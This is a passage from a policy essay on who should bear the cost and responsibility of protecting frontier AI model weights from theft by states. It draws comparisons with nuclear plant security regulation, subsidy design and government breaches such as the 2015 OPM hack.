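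Attacks from the air fall outside the defined threat. A citizens' group asked the commission to make plants build shields that could withstand a jumbo jet. The commission refused because it thought stronger airport and airline security would protect plants better. But it had already ordered plants to prepare to keep their nuclear fuel cool if a fire or explosion destroyed a large area. This division of responsibility fits Calabresi's test well. Screening passengers protects every building a hijacker might choose, not only the one plant a shield would cover. But only the plant's own staff can cool its reactor after a crash.

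The older regulation limits the operator's responsibility according to who the attacker is, while the newer one does so according to what the attacker can do. A limit based on identity would work badly for AI. It would excuse a developer from stopping a foreign intelligence service, even one that used a stolen password any criminal could have bought, and it would give the developer a reason to blame a state after every breach. The 1967 policy also arose from fear of open military attack, which is rare and would bring a military response. States steal secrets routinely in peacetime, so the same exemption would excuse AI developers from defending against most of the danger that the market-failure case is about.

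Dividing responsibility by the attacker's capability would fit RAND's scale. A regulator could require developers to stop every attack up to SL4, whoever was behind it, and leave the government to help against anything stronger. The exact boundary would still be hard to set. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to fix one and preferred that companies and agencies plan their responses together. This approach avoids arguments during an attack, but beforehand each side may wait for the other to pay for security.

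### Who should pay

If weight theft is a risk that developers create by doing business, they should pay to reduce it. They would pass some of the cost on to customers through prices that reflect the risk, and shareholders would bear the rest. If protection against foreign states is national defence, taxpayers should pay for it, as they do for the army.

Nevo's national sprint, a plan from the think tank IFP, leans towards having taxpayers pay, because the government would own the secure data centres. If the centres cost $30 billion and taxpayers paid for everything, the cost would be about $90 per American. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, calls for "strategic co-investment by the government" that would also strengthen the leading developers financially. An obvious objection is that a company worth $1.5 trillion can pay for its own security, and that its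 shareholders would get much of the benefit of a subsidy.

Arnold compares developers to nuclear facilities, but American nuclear plants use private guards, and the industry bears most of the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has argued against federal guards because they would answer to different bosses from the people running the reactor. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), proposed in June, would drop the minimum of ten armed responders at each plant and, with the commission's approval, let a plant rely entirely on police or other armed responders from off site. The commission estimates that the whole package, which also relaxes drug testing and other rules, would save the industry between $557 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. If police forces did more of the work without charging, some of that saving would come at taxpayers' expense.

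The government can also supply a service without paying for it. It could charge developers for vetting their staff, much as national banks pay for their own supervision. A fee can't work for deterrence, which protects developers whether they pay or not, so the government would have to fund it through general taxation or a compulsory levy on the industry.

### How a subsidy can replace private spending or reward neglect

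In the smooth example from earlier sections, the developer spends $347 million on security and the social optimum is $1,314 million. The effect of public money depends on how the government pays it:

| Public support | Developer pays | Taxpayers pay | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $347 million | $0 | 4.5% |
| $300 million of guards and equipment | $47 million | $300 million | 4.5% |
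| 90% of all security spending | $131 million | $1,183 million | 1.4% |
| 90% of spending above $347 million | $444 million | $870 million | 1.4% |

In the second row, the government spends $300 million on security the developer would have bought anyway, so the developer cuts its own spending by the same amount and security does not improve. Economists call this crowding out. To reach the social optimum this way, the government would have to pay the entire $1,314 million.

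Paying a share of each dollar a developer spends on security works better, because it gives the developer a reason to buy more. Limiting the subsidy to spending above $347 million saves taxpayers another $313 million. But the government doesn't know what a developer would have spent without help, and it may use last year's budget as a guide. A developer that spent $347 million last year would then pay $444 million this year. A rival that spent only $100 million would pay $221 million for the same security and receive $223 million more from taxpayers. Developers that expected such a subsidy would therefore gain by delaying their own improvements. Using the same threshold for every developer of a similar size would remove this incentive to delay.

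Public goods can also crowd out private spending, though usually with some gain in safety. If deterrence lowered the initial risk from 20% to 5%, the developer would cut its spending to $124 million. The final chance of theft would fall from 4.5% to 2.2%, so removing three-quarters of the initial risk would only halve the final risk. If intelligence made each dollar of security ten times as effective, which is a generous assumption, the developer would spend only $131 million, but the chance of theft would fall to 1.4%.

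### The government's record with its own secrets

A government that took over more of this work might do it badly. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, the US government's personnel agency, revealed that hackers had stolen records on more than 21 million people, including many files from background investigations for security clearances. RAND calls it the largest breach of federal data in history. A government service that vetted AI researchers would hold the same kind of files, which a foreign intelligence service could use to work out whom to bribe or blackmail.

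The National Security Agency has lost some of its hacking tools. It reportedly knew about a flaw in Microsoft's software for years before Microsoft fixed it. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw, and other hackers soon used it in WannaCry, which infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries. RAND adds that Chinese hackers have several times obtained flaws known to the agency years before the flaws became public.

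The government also has a conflict of interest in warning developers about flaws. When it finds an unknown flaw, it decides whether to report it or keep it for its own spying. A developer that relied on the government might never hear about a flaw that American spies were using, even if a foreign service had found it too.

Secrecy limits what agencies share even when they want to help. IFP acknowledges that the government has withheld some tamper-resistant technology because of its sensitivity. Arnold has written at length about the harm excessive government secrecy does, but still wants the riskiest models and the methods for building them classified as state secrets. That would probably make them harder to steal, but it would also keep many researchers from working on them and stop outsiders from checking the developers' claims.

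Agencies can also be slow. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 19 months to order plants to prepare for a stronger threat, and it did not turn the orders into a general rule until March 2007. In February 2026 Anthropic complained that government action on AI safety had "moved slowly" despite three years of rapid AI progress.

These failures don't show that developers would do better on their own, because successful protection of secrets rarely makes the news and no private company faces as many foreign spies as the National Security Agency does. The failures are still a good reason not to put every developer's best model in one government building, where a single breach could expose them all.

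### How much help developers need

RAND says that SL5, its highest security level, "will likely require assistance from the national security community". This is narrower than the claim that defence against states is the government's job, because it concerns only one level and calls for assistance rather than a takeover. RAND wrote its recommendations for the companies. Its SL4 measures include isolating the machines that store weights, using hardware to limit how fast data can leave them, banning personal devices nearby and testing employees' integrity. A company can do all of this without seeing classified intelligence. RAND does also want companies' security staff to have experience of intelligence agencies, but developers are already recruiting such people.

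A lack of public goods explains little of the gap between SL3 and SL4, which is mostly due to cost, slower research and the time needed to build the defences. It explains more of the gap between SL4 and SL5, because companies need the government's knowledge of attackers, its vetting powers and its hardware techniques to reach SL5.

IFP accepts both diagnoses and wants the government to develop tools that companies could adopt later, voluntarily or because a rule required it. But a developer that gains little from a tool may not use it if it slows research, even if the tool is free. The government could offer vetting and intelligence only to developers that had reached SL4, which would give the others a reason to catch up. However, a state could still steal a model from a developer that had received no warning, and most of the people harmed would have had no say in that developer's security.
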